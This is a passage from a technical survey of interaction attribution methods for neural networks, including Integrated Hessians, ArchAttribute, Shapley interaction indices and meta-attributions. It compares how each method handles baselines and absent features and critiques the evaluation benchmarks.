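If the detector misses an interaction, the proof no longer applies. Scoring the two inputs separately then gives a total of 0 for the AND unit and 2 for the OR unit, instead of 1. The detector can miss interactions that need some features on and others off. Tsang and colleagues assume that no such interaction involves more than three features, arguing that a blank token has no meaning that could combine with real words.

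The function ab(1 − c)(1 − d) breaks this assumption. It equals 1 only when a and b are on and c and d are off. With an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, ArchDetect finds the pairs {a,b} and {c,d} but no connection between them. ArchAttribute then gives {a,b} a score of 1 and {c,d} a score of 0, although the output is 0 at both the input and the baseline. A completeness check would at least catch this error.

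Completeness also gives no reason to score a group by keeping it rather than removing it. Jumelet and Zuidema describe ArchAttribute as the inverse of ablation, which removes a group and measures the fall in the output. Tsang and colleagues prove that ablation satisfies completeness under the same conditions. Under those conditions the two procedures give identical scores, because a group that doesn't interact with its context has the same effect in every context.

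They differ when a group does interact with its context. Tsang and colleagues prefer to keep only the group. In "not very bad", for example, they want to score "very bad" without interference from "not". But the model then has to process fragments, and *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals* (2021) objects that for a task as complex as question answering, masking all but a few tokens can leave a nonsensical input.

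### "Bad" and "awful"

The disagreement is clearest on a film review that Tsang and colleagues simplify to "bad terrible awful horrible movie". Janizek and colleagues had found that "movie" interacted negatively with each adjective, but the adjectives interacted positively with one another. They acknowledged that this may seem counter-intuitive and attributed it to saturation, meaning that one negative adjective is enough to make the phrase negative and each further one matters less.

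Suppose the model's output is 0 for a blank review, −2 for "bad", −2 for "awful" and −3 for both words together. The joint effect is −3. The surplus is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1, because the second adjective lowers the output by only 1 instead of 2. The OR unit shows the same pattern with the signs reversed.

Tsang and colleagues argue that a positive score for "bad, awful" can't be interpreted as an attribution. A reader who sees a positive score for the pair will probably conclude that the model treated the words as praise. Tsang and colleagues also reasonably object to Janizek and colleagues calling the interaction value the "combined effect" of two features on the output, since that phrase describes the joint effect much better than it describes a score of +1 for "bad, awful".

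But the positive surplus is correct, because the model does treat the adjectives as partly redundant. The joint effect of −3 doesn't show this. It would also be −3 if the words contributed −1.5 each with no interaction, or if they contributed nothing separately and −3 together. I think Tsang and colleagues are right that the surplus is a bad number to colour a phrase with, but that doesn't make the joint effect a better measure of interaction, since it can be large when there is no interaction.

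Later theoretical work treats the surplus and the joint effect as answers to separate questions. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) distinguish joint effects, which are useful when single features such as pixels mean little, from interaction effects, which reveal synergy and redundancy. They classify ArchAttribute as a joint effect. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn similarly distinguish a group's marginal interaction, which excludes what its smaller subgroups account for, from its total interaction, which includes it.

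### What each number is good for

The joint effect is the better choice for summarising a prediction. If someone wants to know which phrases made a review negative, "bad, awful" should count as negative. The joint effect also extends easily to large groups of features, whereas the surplus of five features has no everyday meaning.

The surplus is more useful for understanding how a model reached its answer. Janizek and colleagues compared two networks on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT predicted positive with 98.2% confidence, and a small convolutional network predicted negative with 97.6% confidence. DistilBERT had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad", while the convolutional network had mostly negative interactions, such as between "movie" and "bad". The joint effect of "not bad" might also have differed between the models, but it would not have shown whether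 the difference came from the combination or from the separate words.

Sometimes the user cares about the surplus. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells from patients responded to pairs of drugs. The presence of Venetoclax was the most important feature, but its effect varied from sample to sample. Integrated Hessians traced some of this variation to a strong negative interaction with a second drug, Artemisinin, and separate data confirmed that the two do less together than their individual effects would suggest. A researcher looking for drugs that strengthen each other needs this surplus. The combination could still work well even though the surplus is negative, so a doctor deciding whether it works at all needs the joint effect.

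Neither the surplus nor the joint effect is enough to identify how the features interact. In the table below, "a unless b" means a(1 − b), so b blocks a.

| Function at (1,1) | a alone | b alone | Joint effect | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| a AND b | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| a OR b | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a unless b | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

AND and OR have the same joint effect, while OR and blocking have the same surplus. The second overlap matters for text because the surplus alone can't distinguish redundancy ("bad, awful") from cancellation. Reporting both numbers distinguishes all four functions.

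*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) replaces the numbers with labels. It compares a feature's effect alone with its effect in context. A feature is "amplified" if the context strengthens its effect, as in AND. If the context weakens its effect, the feature is "redundant" when the remaining features make up at least half of the loss, as in OR, and "gated" when they make up less. If its effect changes sign, it is "reversed". In the table, a is gated in "a unless b". The labels are easier to read than a signed score, but they depend on cut-offs, such as half of the loss.

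### Meta-attributions

Integrated Hessians mixes main effects with interactions because it varies both features at once. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, avoid this by keeping one feature switched on. They choose any attribution method and any feature i, and treat i's score as the payoff of a game in which the other features are the players:

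νᵢ(S) = the attribution of i when only i and the features in S are present

The meta-attribution from j to i is the Shapley value of j in this game. It measures how much adding j changes i's score, averaged over the orders in which the other features can be added. The individual effect of i is its score when no other features are present. Because the Shapley value satisfies completeness, the individual effect and the meta-attributions from all other features add up to i's original score.

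With two features, the meta-attribution is i's score with j present minus its score with j absent. DFIM does the same subtraction with DeepLIFT's scores. With integrated gradients, the subtraction again gives +1/2 for the AND unit and −1/2 for the OR unit.

The meta-attributions in the two directions add up to +1 and −1, the true surpluses. This happens for two features with any complete attribution method, because the two features' scores add up to the joint effect, and subtracting each feature's effect alone leaves the surplus. This holds even for min(x₁, x₂) at (1,3), where Integrated Hessians finds no interaction.

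For larger numbers of features, Baniecki and colleagues prove that adding the two directions gives the Shapley-Taylor score when the underlying method is the Shapley value. With integrated gradients, the sum is an index called Sum of Powers, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn had proposed to separate main effects from interactions. Meta-attributions therefore side with the surplus, but they split it into two directed parts. The paper's example is x₁ + x₁x₂², where x₂ has no effect alone:

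| Method | Share of x₁x₂² counted as main effects | From x₂ to x₁ | From x₁ to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 5/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Meta-attributions of integrated gradients | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Meta-attributions of Shapley values | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The direction of a meta-attribution can come from the attribution method rather than the model. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1,3), integrated gradients gives a meta-attribution of 1 from x₂ to x₁ and 0 from x₁ to x₂, while Shapley values give 1/2 for both. Because a meta-attribution explains an attribution, any fault in the attribution carries over. For example, gradient times input isn't complete, and its meta-attributions for x₁x₂² add up to three times the function's value.

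The advantage is that the approach works with methods that have no interaction version of their own. Baniecki and colleagues applied it to AttnLRP, which passes scores backwards through a transformer, on the language model Gemma 3. In a prompt about a radiology report, the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", but that of "pulmonary" lowered the score of "embolism". They describe these examples as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts.

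They also ran a larger test on CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They combined four photographs into a grid and measured how much of the interaction linked each word to the photograph of its object. With four objects named, ordinary attention maps scored 0.25, which is chance, and the meta-attribution version scored 0.90. An ordinary map is the same for every word, so it cannot link words to different photographs. Two existing interaction methods are a fairer comparison, and they scored 0.79 and 0.86.

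Computing meta-attributions exactly is practical for fewer than about 20 players. Longer prompts require sampling, as with ordinary Shapley values.

### Which axioms each method satisfies

Both sides of the dispute appeal to axioms. The table applies the ordinary definitions of these axioms to each method. Tsang and colleagues added the Set Attribution axiom. If a model is a sum of functions of separate groups of features, and each function can reach zero, then each group's score must equal the value of its function. For example, in x₁x₂ + x₃, the group {x₁, x₂} should score x₁x₂.

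| Method | Completeness | Set Attribution | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | Yes | No | Only for smooth networks | Yes | Yes |
| Contextual decomposition | No | No | No | No | No |
| Shapley interaction index | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ArchAttribute | If groups do not interact | If the functions are zero at the baseline | Yes | For fixed groups | Yes |
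| Meta-attributions of integrated gradients | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries differ from the published ones. The survey by Tsang and colleagues marks the Shapley interaction index, SHAP and Shapley-Taylor as failing linearity and symmetry, although both axioms are part of how these methods are defined. Janizek and colleagues correctly say that the Shapley interaction index satisfies both.

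The two papers also disagree about contextual decomposition, which Janizek and colleagues call symmetry-preserving by definition. The function a + b, written as ReLU(a + 1) − ReLU(−a − 1) + b − 1, is a counterexample. Swapping a and b never changes the output, but at (1,1) the image-network rules give {a} a score of 4/3 and {b} a score of 2/3 because of how they divide the biases.

Integrated Hessians has a similar problem in ReLU networks. Applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, but applying softplus twice does not. At an input of 0 with k = 10, one softplus gives 0.069 and two give 0.110. Two ReLU networks that compute the same function can therefore compute different functions when softplus replaces ReLU, and get different scores.

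Set Attribution is the only axiom in the table on which ArchAttribute does better than every other method, and Tsang and colleagues' evidence for this is flawed. Their counterexample to the other methods is ReLU(x₁ + x₃ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) + 1, which they split into the first ReLU and the rest. The axiom doesn't apply to this split because it requires each part to be zero for some input, and the rest is always at least 1. They also state that Integrated Hessians always gives x₂ a score of zero, which overlooks the gradient term in Γᵢᵢ. Removing the final +1 repairs the example. With x₁ and x₃ going from −1 to 1, the group {x₁, x₃} should then score 3, but its surplus is only 1.

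Even with a valid counterexample, the Set Attribution axiom cannot settle the dispute. For OR(a,b) + c, with all inputs going from 0 to 1, the axiom requires a score of 1 for {a,b}. Shapley-Taylor gives a and b a score of 1 each and the pair −1, which also add up to 1. It fails the axiom only because it divides the group's contribution into smaller parts. The axiom requires a group's score to include everything that happens inside the group, which is the joint effect. Someone who wants to know whether a and b depend on each other has no reason to accept that requirement.

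## What it means for a feature to be absent

The surplus and the joint effect both compare an input with versions of it in which some features are absent. Most networks can't run with a feature missing, so every method has to put something in its place. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Archipelago use a fixed baseline. Expected gradients and DeepSHAP average over examples from the data, and SOC replaces the words around a phrase with words from a language model. Contextual decomposition has no explicit baseline, but it still uses zero to represent absence.

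### One product, three baselines

The function x₁x₂ at the input (1,1) shows how much depends on this choice.

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Integrated gradients | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (1/2, 1/2) | +1 |
| (1,0) | 0 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (2,0) | 0 | (−1/2, 3/2) | −1 |

Suppose the model computes the product x₁x₂ and the input is (1,1). With a baseline of (1,0), x₁ never changes, so x₂ gets all the credit. With a baseline of (2,0), x₁ falls from 2 to 1, which lowers the product, so its score is negative. For a baseline (p,q), the surplus, which is the joint effect of the two features minus the sum of their separate effects, is (1 − p)(1 − q). It is zero if the baseline matches the input on either feature, and it changes sign if the baseline moves to the other side of the input on one of them. The same two features can therefore look synergistic, independent or redundant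 depending on the baseline.

Changing the baseline can change how features rank, even when they don't interact. At the input (2,4), the features of the linear model 3x₁ + x₂ get scores of (6,4) with a baseline of (0,0) and (1.5,3) with a baseline of (1.5,1).

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero, so that the scores divide up the output itself. All three baselines in the table pass this check. Sundararajan and colleagues also want the baseline to contain no signal, as a black image contains no objects. They explain that the check alone isn't enough, because someone could alter a picture of a microscope very slightly so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If this picture were the baseline for an image of an elephant, the attributions would contain traces of the microscope.

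### When the baseline is itself a meaningful value

But objects can also be black. Integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so with a black baseline a black pixel always scores zero. A baseline of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show a photograph of a killer whale whose black parts get no credit when the baseline is black. They also imagine a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level is 0 and the baseline is 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the prediction, although a level of 0 would be fatal.

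DeepLIFT also gives no credit to features that match the baseline, because it too works with differences from the baseline. Contextual decomposition has the same problem in image networks. If every pixel in a group is zero, β starts at zero and stays there as long as the rest of the image contributes something to each neuron. Many networks first subtract the average colour from an image, so the colour that gets no credit is the average one instead of black.

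Using average values as the baseline doesn't avoid the problem. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies integrated gradients to the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model with three variables, using the average state as the baseline. All three variables get little importance near the centre of the system's motion. The paper also warns that an average state may never occur, which is a problem for a model trained only on states that do occur.

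Sturmfels and colleagues consider four other baselines for images:

- The valid image furthest from the input never matches it, but it contains a lot of information about the input, as a photographic negative does.
- A blurred copy looks like missing information to a person, but it favours edges, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes when blurred.
- Uniform random noise favours no colour, but some of its pixels will match the input by chance.
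- Noise centred on the input has the same problem.

### Expected gradients

Averaging over many baselines removes the chance matches. Expected gradients, which Erion and colleagues proposed, draws the baselines from a distribution D, usually the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ from D and t from 0 to 1 of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′))

In practice, each sample pairs a random training example with a random point on the line from that example to the input. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over the baselines. A black pixel now gets credit if that pixel is usually brighter in other images and the model responds to the difference. Sturmfels and colleagues note that the scores converge more slowly than those of integrated gradients, because both the baseline and the point on the line vary between samples.

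For x₁x₂ at (1,1), with the four combinations of 0 and 1 as equally likely baselines, expected gradients gives (3/8, 3/8). The average surplus over the same baselines is only 1/4, because three of the four share at least one feature value with the input and so have zero surplus. Averaging over data therefore shrinks the interactions between common values. If each feature had the value 1 in 90% of the data, independently of the other, the average surplus would be 0.01.

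Expected gradients can also give too much credit to the background of a picture, according to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023). If the background is black, a black baseline gives it a score of zero. But expected gradients uses other training images as baselines, and where these are not black, the difference between the picture and the baseline is no longer zero.

The user still has to choose D. *FRInGe* (2026) describes the remedies for baseline dependence as averaging over baselines, building sets of them or weighting them. These make the result less sensitive to any single baseline, but the distribution or weights can still be wrong for the user's question.

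### Experiments on images and tables

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring pixels with average or blurred values and measured how far the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring, which suggests that a baseline does better when the test removes pixels in the same way the baseline represents absence. When they removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines did about the same and only slightly better than random scores.

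In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on five tabular datasets with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP. They replaced the top features with random noise and measured the fall in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. No baseline was best in every case. Averages over training data, constant values, blurred values and noise centred on the input generally did well. Uniform noise and the most distant example often failed to beat a random control.

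Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. The results for uniform noise fit this idea on tables, where the noise produces implausible rows, but not on images, where it was among the best baselines despite looking nothing like a photograph. The success of the centred noise doesn't support the idea either, since that noise follows the input being explained rather than the data as a whole.

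Both experiments measure how useful each ranking is for lowering the model's output or accuracy, but not how much the rankings differ. Two baselines could do equally well while choosing different features, especially if the features are redundant.

### Absence in text

Text has no equivalent of a black pixel, so a word's absence is usually represented by a vector of zeros in place of its embedding, the padding token that fills up short texts, or the mask token that some models learn to replace with a word. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended zeros, though they admitted that a zero embedding is not a valid input. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, which makes a zero embedding the limiting case of an unimportant word.

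Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, tested this on a RoBERTa model that scores how much a text expresses agency, the capacity to set and pursue goals. They used nearly 5,000 tweets and sentences and four baselines: zeros, padding, masks and the average embedding. The choice of baseline made little difference to how far the output changed when they removed the words with the highest attributions or kept only those words. Masks were consistently the worst, and the other three were about equal. They preferred zeros mainly because the model's output at that baseline was usually closest to zero, so the attributions add up to roughly the model's output for the text. This is convenient, but it doesn't make zeros a better representation of absence, as the three baselines for x₁x₂ show.

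The poor result for masks is surprising because RoBERTa was originally trained on text with masks, but that text had only occasional gaps, whereas the baseline consists entirely of masks. The case for masks is stronger in a diffusion language model, which learns to recover text with masks at any position. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask as the baseline for such a model because it has learned to treat a mask as "no information at this position". The paper goes too far in also claiming that integrated gradients then follows a path of states the model was trained on, since replacing words with masks during training doesn't produce the blends of mask and word along the path.

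Most large language models are autoregressive (they predict each token from the ones before it) and have no learned symbol for a missing word. In *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), integrated gradients with a zero baseline gave far too much credit to tokens early in the prompt and obscured "Columbia", the word that decided the answer. The gradients were very large near the baseline, where the inputs least resemble text, so this part of the path dominated the total. They were probably large because normalization layers enlarge tiny embeddings to ordinary size, which makes the output very sensitive to small changes in them. This example is only one prompt, but it shows why good results on a RoBERTa classifier may not carry over to autoregressive models.

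Real prompts can also serve as baselines. *XU-RS* (2026) applies expected gradients to language models, with 256 training prompts as baselines for SmolLM3 and three collections of 1,024 for a Llama model. Each baseline contains real tokens, but the method compares a word with whatever token has the same position in an unrelated prompt. To check the scores, *XU-RS* sets the embedding of the highest-scoring token to zero and compares the effect with that of 20 randomly chosen tokens. The scores and the check therefore use different definitions of absence, so if they disagreed, it would be hard to know which was wrong.

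### Composition and order in DNA

DNA gives a clearer example of how attributions from two baselines can measure different things. Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible DeepLIFT results with both. The first baseline sets every position to the background frequencies of A, C, G and T, a blend of all four letters. The second uses shuffled copies of the sequence, which have the same letters in a different order, and the results are averaged over the copies.

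Suppose a model counts the letters G and C, and a sequence of ten letters has eight that are G or C. If the four letters are equally common in the background, each G or C scores +0.5 and each A or T scores −0.5, for a total of +3. If the background is shuffled copies of the sequence instead, each G or C scores +0.2 and each A or T scores −0.8, for a total of 0. Shuffling never changes the count, so this total correctly shows that the order of the letters doesn't affect the model's output.

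Shuffled copies therefore work well for finding motifs, which depend on order, but poorly for discovering that a model predicts binding from the overall composition of the DNA. Using the background frequencies as the reference would reveal that, but they do not correspond to any possible sequence.

A baseline can also remove just one aspect of a feature. The model in *Beyond Attention* (2026) represents each species of gut microbe by adding an embedding for its identity to one for its abundance. The baseline keeps the identity and sets the abundance to its learned zero state. The scores then show the effect of each species' abundance, and the network never receives a microbe without a species identity.

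### Inputs unlike anything in training

A mixture of a realistic baseline and a realistic input may itself be unrealistic. The risk is greatest for Shapley values and occlusion because they run the model on such mixtures, for example a photograph with half its patches blacked out. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected in 2017 that this would cause artefacts in Shapley values. Integrated gradients also runs the model on unusual inputs, but it moves all the features gradually from their baseline values to their input values together, instead of combining the input values of some features with the baseline values of others.

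Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that detects brain tumours. It correctly classified a scan as "tumor", but when they blacked out irrelevant patches, its prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An attribution method would therefore count those patches as evidence of a tumour. Masking systematically pushed the network's predictions towards "healthy". Sridhar and colleagues measure this missingness bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and unmasked inputs.

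Their remedy, MCal, leaves the model alone and corrects its logits z:

R(z) = Wz + b

MCal fits W and b so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the original prediction on the full input. In tests on medical images, medical questions put to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, and tables of patient data, MCal often reduced the bias as much as retraining the model on masked inputs, or more. Replacing features with more natural values had inconsistent results, and using a model's built-in support for missing values sometimes made the bias worse.

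MCal's training target is a weakness. If the mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer, but the target is still "tumour". The measure of bias has a similar problem, because predictions on masked inputs can have the right class frequencies and still be wrong for individual patients. MCal's effect on explanations depends on which output they explain. Shapley values are linear, so for logits the constant b cancels, and a single correction only mixes the original Shapley values of the different classes. It can change them in other ways if the explanation uses probabilities.

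### Hiding a feature from Shapley values

Sridhar and colleagues also warn that people can exploit unrealistic inputs to hide a model's use of race or gender. For example, a lender's data might have several pairs of columns that always match, such as age in years and age in months, rescaled to the same range. Race and income are each coded 0 or 1. The model returns the applicant's race if every pair matches closely, and income otherwise, so it uses only race for every real applicant.

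When an applicant whose features are all 1 is compared with a baseline of zeros, the mixtures for Shapley values often include one column of a pair without the other, and the model then uses income. With one pair, race gets 2/3 of the credit and income 1/3, but with five pairs, race gets 21% and income 79%. The duplicated columns get no credit, and the scores add up correctly, so the explanation passes a completeness check.

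Integrated gradients gives race all the credit, because matching columns move together along the straight line from the baseline to the input. But the method isn't safe in general, since a dishonest developer could also make the model behave differently at intermediate values on that line, such as a race of 0.5.

### Two features that are always equal

Using only realistic inputs would defeat the lender's trick. Sarpong and Commey distinguish two ways to average over the data when the features in a set S are present. The interventional value averages the output over inputs that keep the features in S and take the others from random examples, even when the result is implausible. The conditional value averages the output over examples that match the input on S. The two agree only if the features are independent.

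In the earlier example, where a and b are both 0 in half of the data and both 1 in the rest, the conditional value gave b half the credit although the model does not use b. The conditional value also gets interactions wrong, as adding the AND and OR units shows. The scores below are Shapley values at (1,1).

| Model | Interventional: a, b | Interventional surplus | Conditional: a, b | Conditional surplus |
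|---|---|---|---|---|
| a only | 1/2, 0 | 0 | 1/4, 1/4 | −1/2 |
| AND unit | 1/4, 1/4 | +1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | −1/2 |
| OR unit | 1/4, 1/4 | −1/2 | 1/4, 1/4 | −1/2 |

The conditional value gives all three models the same explanation, with a negative interaction even for a model that doesn't use b. The −1/2 describes the data, in which b adds no information once we know a.

The interventional value differs between the models only because it is computed by running them on (1,0) and (0,1), which never occur in the data. Training did not constrain the models' outputs on these inputs, so a network could end up as an AND or an OR by accident, and no one could tell which from its predictions on real data. Researchers describe this as a choice between being "true to the model" and "true to the data".

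SOC's sampler is close to the conditional side, but SOC still masks the phrase itself, so it doesn't avoid artificial inputs completely.

### Choosing a kind of absence for a question

Someone who wants to know whether a model uses a feature such as race should choose interventional absence. Because the mixed inputs can hide that use, they should also change race in otherwise real applications and see whether the model's output changes. The conditional value is better for questions about the data, such as which measurements to stop collecting.

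A single baseline makes sense when the user has a particular comparison in mind. An applicant who wants to know why the model rejected her but accepted someone else can use the other person's application as the baseline. Shuffled DNA and zero abundance are also defensible because each removes exactly what the question is about. Without a natural comparison, an average over relevant data is easier to defend than an arbitrary constant, as long as users remember that it shrinks interactions between common values.

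Experiments could test whether a given stand-in for a missing feature does what people assume, though more data won't settle which question to ask. The clearest gap is in autoregressive language models. Researchers could train one to treat a special token as missing information and compare its explanations with those from zeros, padding and real prompts. They could also measure how much the choice of baseline matters by reporting the rank correlation between attributions from different baselines for the same predictions. If a word ranks first under every defensible baseline, users don't need to choose between them.

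## Whether the scores match what the model computes

Once we have chosen a baseline, we can measure the joint effect and the surplus of two features directly by running the model four times. But a long text has thousands of pairs, and many methods also average over contexts, so researchers usually test the scores less directly. They simulate data with known interactions, compare the scores with human annotations, remove the highest-scoring features, or give the network random weights. A method can do well on any of these tests for reasons that have little to do with how accurate its scores are.

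### Simulated data with known interactions

Janizek and colleagues tested Integrated Hessians, which applies integrated gradients to its own output, against four other methods: contextual decomposition (CD), a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index, the second derivatives at the input (the input Hessian), and Neural Interaction Detection, which infers interactions from the weights in a network's first layer.

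In the main test, each example had 10 independent features drawn from a normal distribution. The label was a weighted sum of 20 terms, each involving a different pair of features. The test had five versions, with terms of the form tanh(xᵢ + xⱼ), cos(xᵢ + xⱼ), xᵢxⱼ, max(xᵢ, xⱼ) or min(xᵢ, xⱼ). A ReLU network learned to predict the labels almost perfectly, so a good method should find the 20 terms and rank them by size.

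To score the rankings, they adapted remove-and-retrain, a test that Hooker and colleagues designed for single features. The original test deletes the top features from every example, trains a new network on what is left, and measures how much worse it performs. A new network is trained because deletion creates inputs unlike the original training data. However, the new network can rely on other features, so the test shows which features carry information in the data, not which ones the original network used. If either of two features is enough to predict the label, as in the OR unit, the new network performs just as well when one is deleted.

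Deleting both features of a pair removes their main effects along with their interaction. In x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃x₄, only x₃ and x₄ interact, but deleting x₁ and x₂ changes the output more. Janizek and colleagues therefore changed the labels instead of the features. They multiplied the top-ranked pair's term in the labels by random noise, retrained the network five times, and then moved on to the next pair. The error grows fastest for a method that ranks the pairs with the largest terms first.

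Integrated Hessians beat CD, Neural Interaction Detection and the input Hessian on all five kinds of term. According to the appendix, the sampled Shapley index did equally well, despite the claim in the main text that Integrated Hessians beat every method.

The test also does not isolate the interaction, because the noise damages the whole term, and every kind of term except the product includes main effects. For example, with a baseline of zeros, max(x₁, x₂) at (1,3) is 3, but its surplus is 3 − 1 − 3 = −1. A method that measured the surplus perfectly could therefore rank the terms in the wrong order by this test's standard.

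In a second experiment, Janizek and colleagues directly compared the scores with the true interactions. They used five features and all ten pairs, with coefficients from 10 to 1 in size. The table gives rank correlations, first for scores averaged over all examples and then for individual predictions.

| Method | Products, average | Products, individual | Max/min, average | Max/min, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
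| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Input Hessian | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |
| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.855 | – | 0.878 | – |
| CD | 0.794 | 0.002 | −0.285 | 0.000 |

The input Hessian shows why the table needs both kinds of column. The second derivative of 10x₁x₂ is 10 for every input, so the Hessian ranks the pairs correctly on average but doesn't reflect how much the term contributes to a particular prediction. CD did badly on individual predictions for both kinds of term.

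No method did well on individual predictions with maxima and minima. This may be partly because the "true" values were again whole terms, which can have the opposite sign from the surplus. If so, 0.313 and 0.271 understate how well both methods measure interactions, and the small difference between them means little.

These experiments are still the best evidence for Integrated Hessians, because the interactions were known in advance. But the networks were small, and each interaction involved only two features. Good results on ten independent features may not carry over to the words of a sentence, which are correlated and may interact in larger groups.

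### Run times

Janizek and colleagues also timed each method on 1,000 examples, using five-layer networks with 5, 50 and 500 input features. Integrated Hessians was slower than the other methods with few features but scaled better, because a graphics processor can compute many of its second derivatives in parallel. The other methods, apart from the input Hessian, need separate model runs, and the number of runs grows at least with the square of the number of features. The Shapley index could not finish with 500 features, even with 200 samples. They estimated that it would have taken 1,000 hours.

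Scoring every pair of inputs in a photograph is impractical, even with methods that scale better than the alternatives. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so a full grid of pair scores would have about 23 billion cells. Methods for images therefore score larger segments or compute only part of the grid.

### Archipelago's hidden AND functions

Tsang and colleagues tested ArchDetect, the part of Archipelago that finds interactions, on four functions of 40 features. Every feature was 1 in the input and −1 in the baseline. F₁ was a sum of products of feature pairs. The others contained large AND functions, which equal 1 if every feature in a group has a required value and −1 otherwise. In F₂, two overlapping groups of 20 features had to match the input. In F₃, one of the groups had to match the baseline instead. F₄ had one group of 20 and one group of three that mixed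 input and baseline values.

The scores below measure how well each method ranked interacting pairs above the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ | F₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Two-way analysis of variance | 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
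| Neural Interaction Detection | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.56 |

Integrated Hessians also scored 1.0 on F₁, but it doesn't apply to the others.

ArchDetect does well on the AND functions because it checks each pair twice, once with all other features at their input values and once with all others at the baseline. Two features in a group of 20 show an interaction only when the other 18 have their required values. If we set the other features at random, this happens on average once in 262,144 tries.

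Tsang and colleagues explain that the other methods were not designed for these contexts. This can't be the whole explanation for the two Shapley indices. In F₂, each group of 20 features joined by an AND adds 2/19 to the exact Shapley interaction index of every pair in the group, and 1/95 to the exact Shapley-Taylor index. Pairs with no group in common score zero on both indices, so exact scores would have ranked the pairs perfectly. (This calculation is original to this text.) Computing exact scores by brute force would take 2⁴⁰ model runs, so the failures most likely come from estimating the indices with too few samples. That is a practical disadvantage, but it doesn't mean the indices measure the wrong thing.

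The functions also suit ArchDetect. None includes an interaction like ab(1 − c)(1 − d), which its assumptions exclude.

### Agreement with human annotations

For real models, Tsang and colleagues compared the scores with human annotations. They ran Jin and colleagues' tests on a BERT classifier of film reviews from SST. These tests compare word scores with a linear model's coefficients, and phrase scores with people's sentiment ratings. For images, they divided photographs into segments and tested whether the segments that scored highest for the network's predicted class were those people had labelled with that class. The table uses only the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores. The first two columns are correlations, and in the last column 0.5 is chance.

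| Method | Words | Phrases | Image segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.809 | 0.836 | 0.919 |
| Sampling and occlusion (SOC) | 0.768 | 0.794 | – |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD) | 0.709 | 0.742 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.568 | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Leaving the group out | 0.427 | 0.639 | 0.705 |
| Shapley-Taylor index | 0.754 | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Integrated Hessians | – | 0.128 | – |
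| Shapley interaction index | 0.168 | −0.018 | 0.530 |

ArchAttribute, the scoring part of Archipelago, scored highest in every comparison. But these annotations record human judgement rather than the model's computation. If a network relies on skates to recognise a hockey puck, an accurate explanation would receive a lower score because the skates are not part of the puck.

ArchAttribute also has an advantage on phrases that is unrelated to interactions. It runs the model on the phrase with everything else blanked out, which is close to classifying the sentiment of the phrase by itself. If the classifier is accurate on short phrases, the result will match the ratings. Leaving the phrase out matched the ratings much less well, but this doesn't make it a less accurate account of how the phrase affected the whole review.

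The surplus-based methods at the bottom of the phrase column were not designed for this test. For example, the correct surplus of +1 for "bad, awful" counts as a mistake because people rate the phrase as negative. A fairer test would have added the effects of the single words to the surplus and compared the total with the ratings.

Another problem is that the test uses only the extreme scores, so each method is tested on a slightly different set of phrases. This probably doesn't explain ArchAttribute's lead, because Tsang and colleagues report similar results at other cut-offs.

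### Removing pixels from photographs

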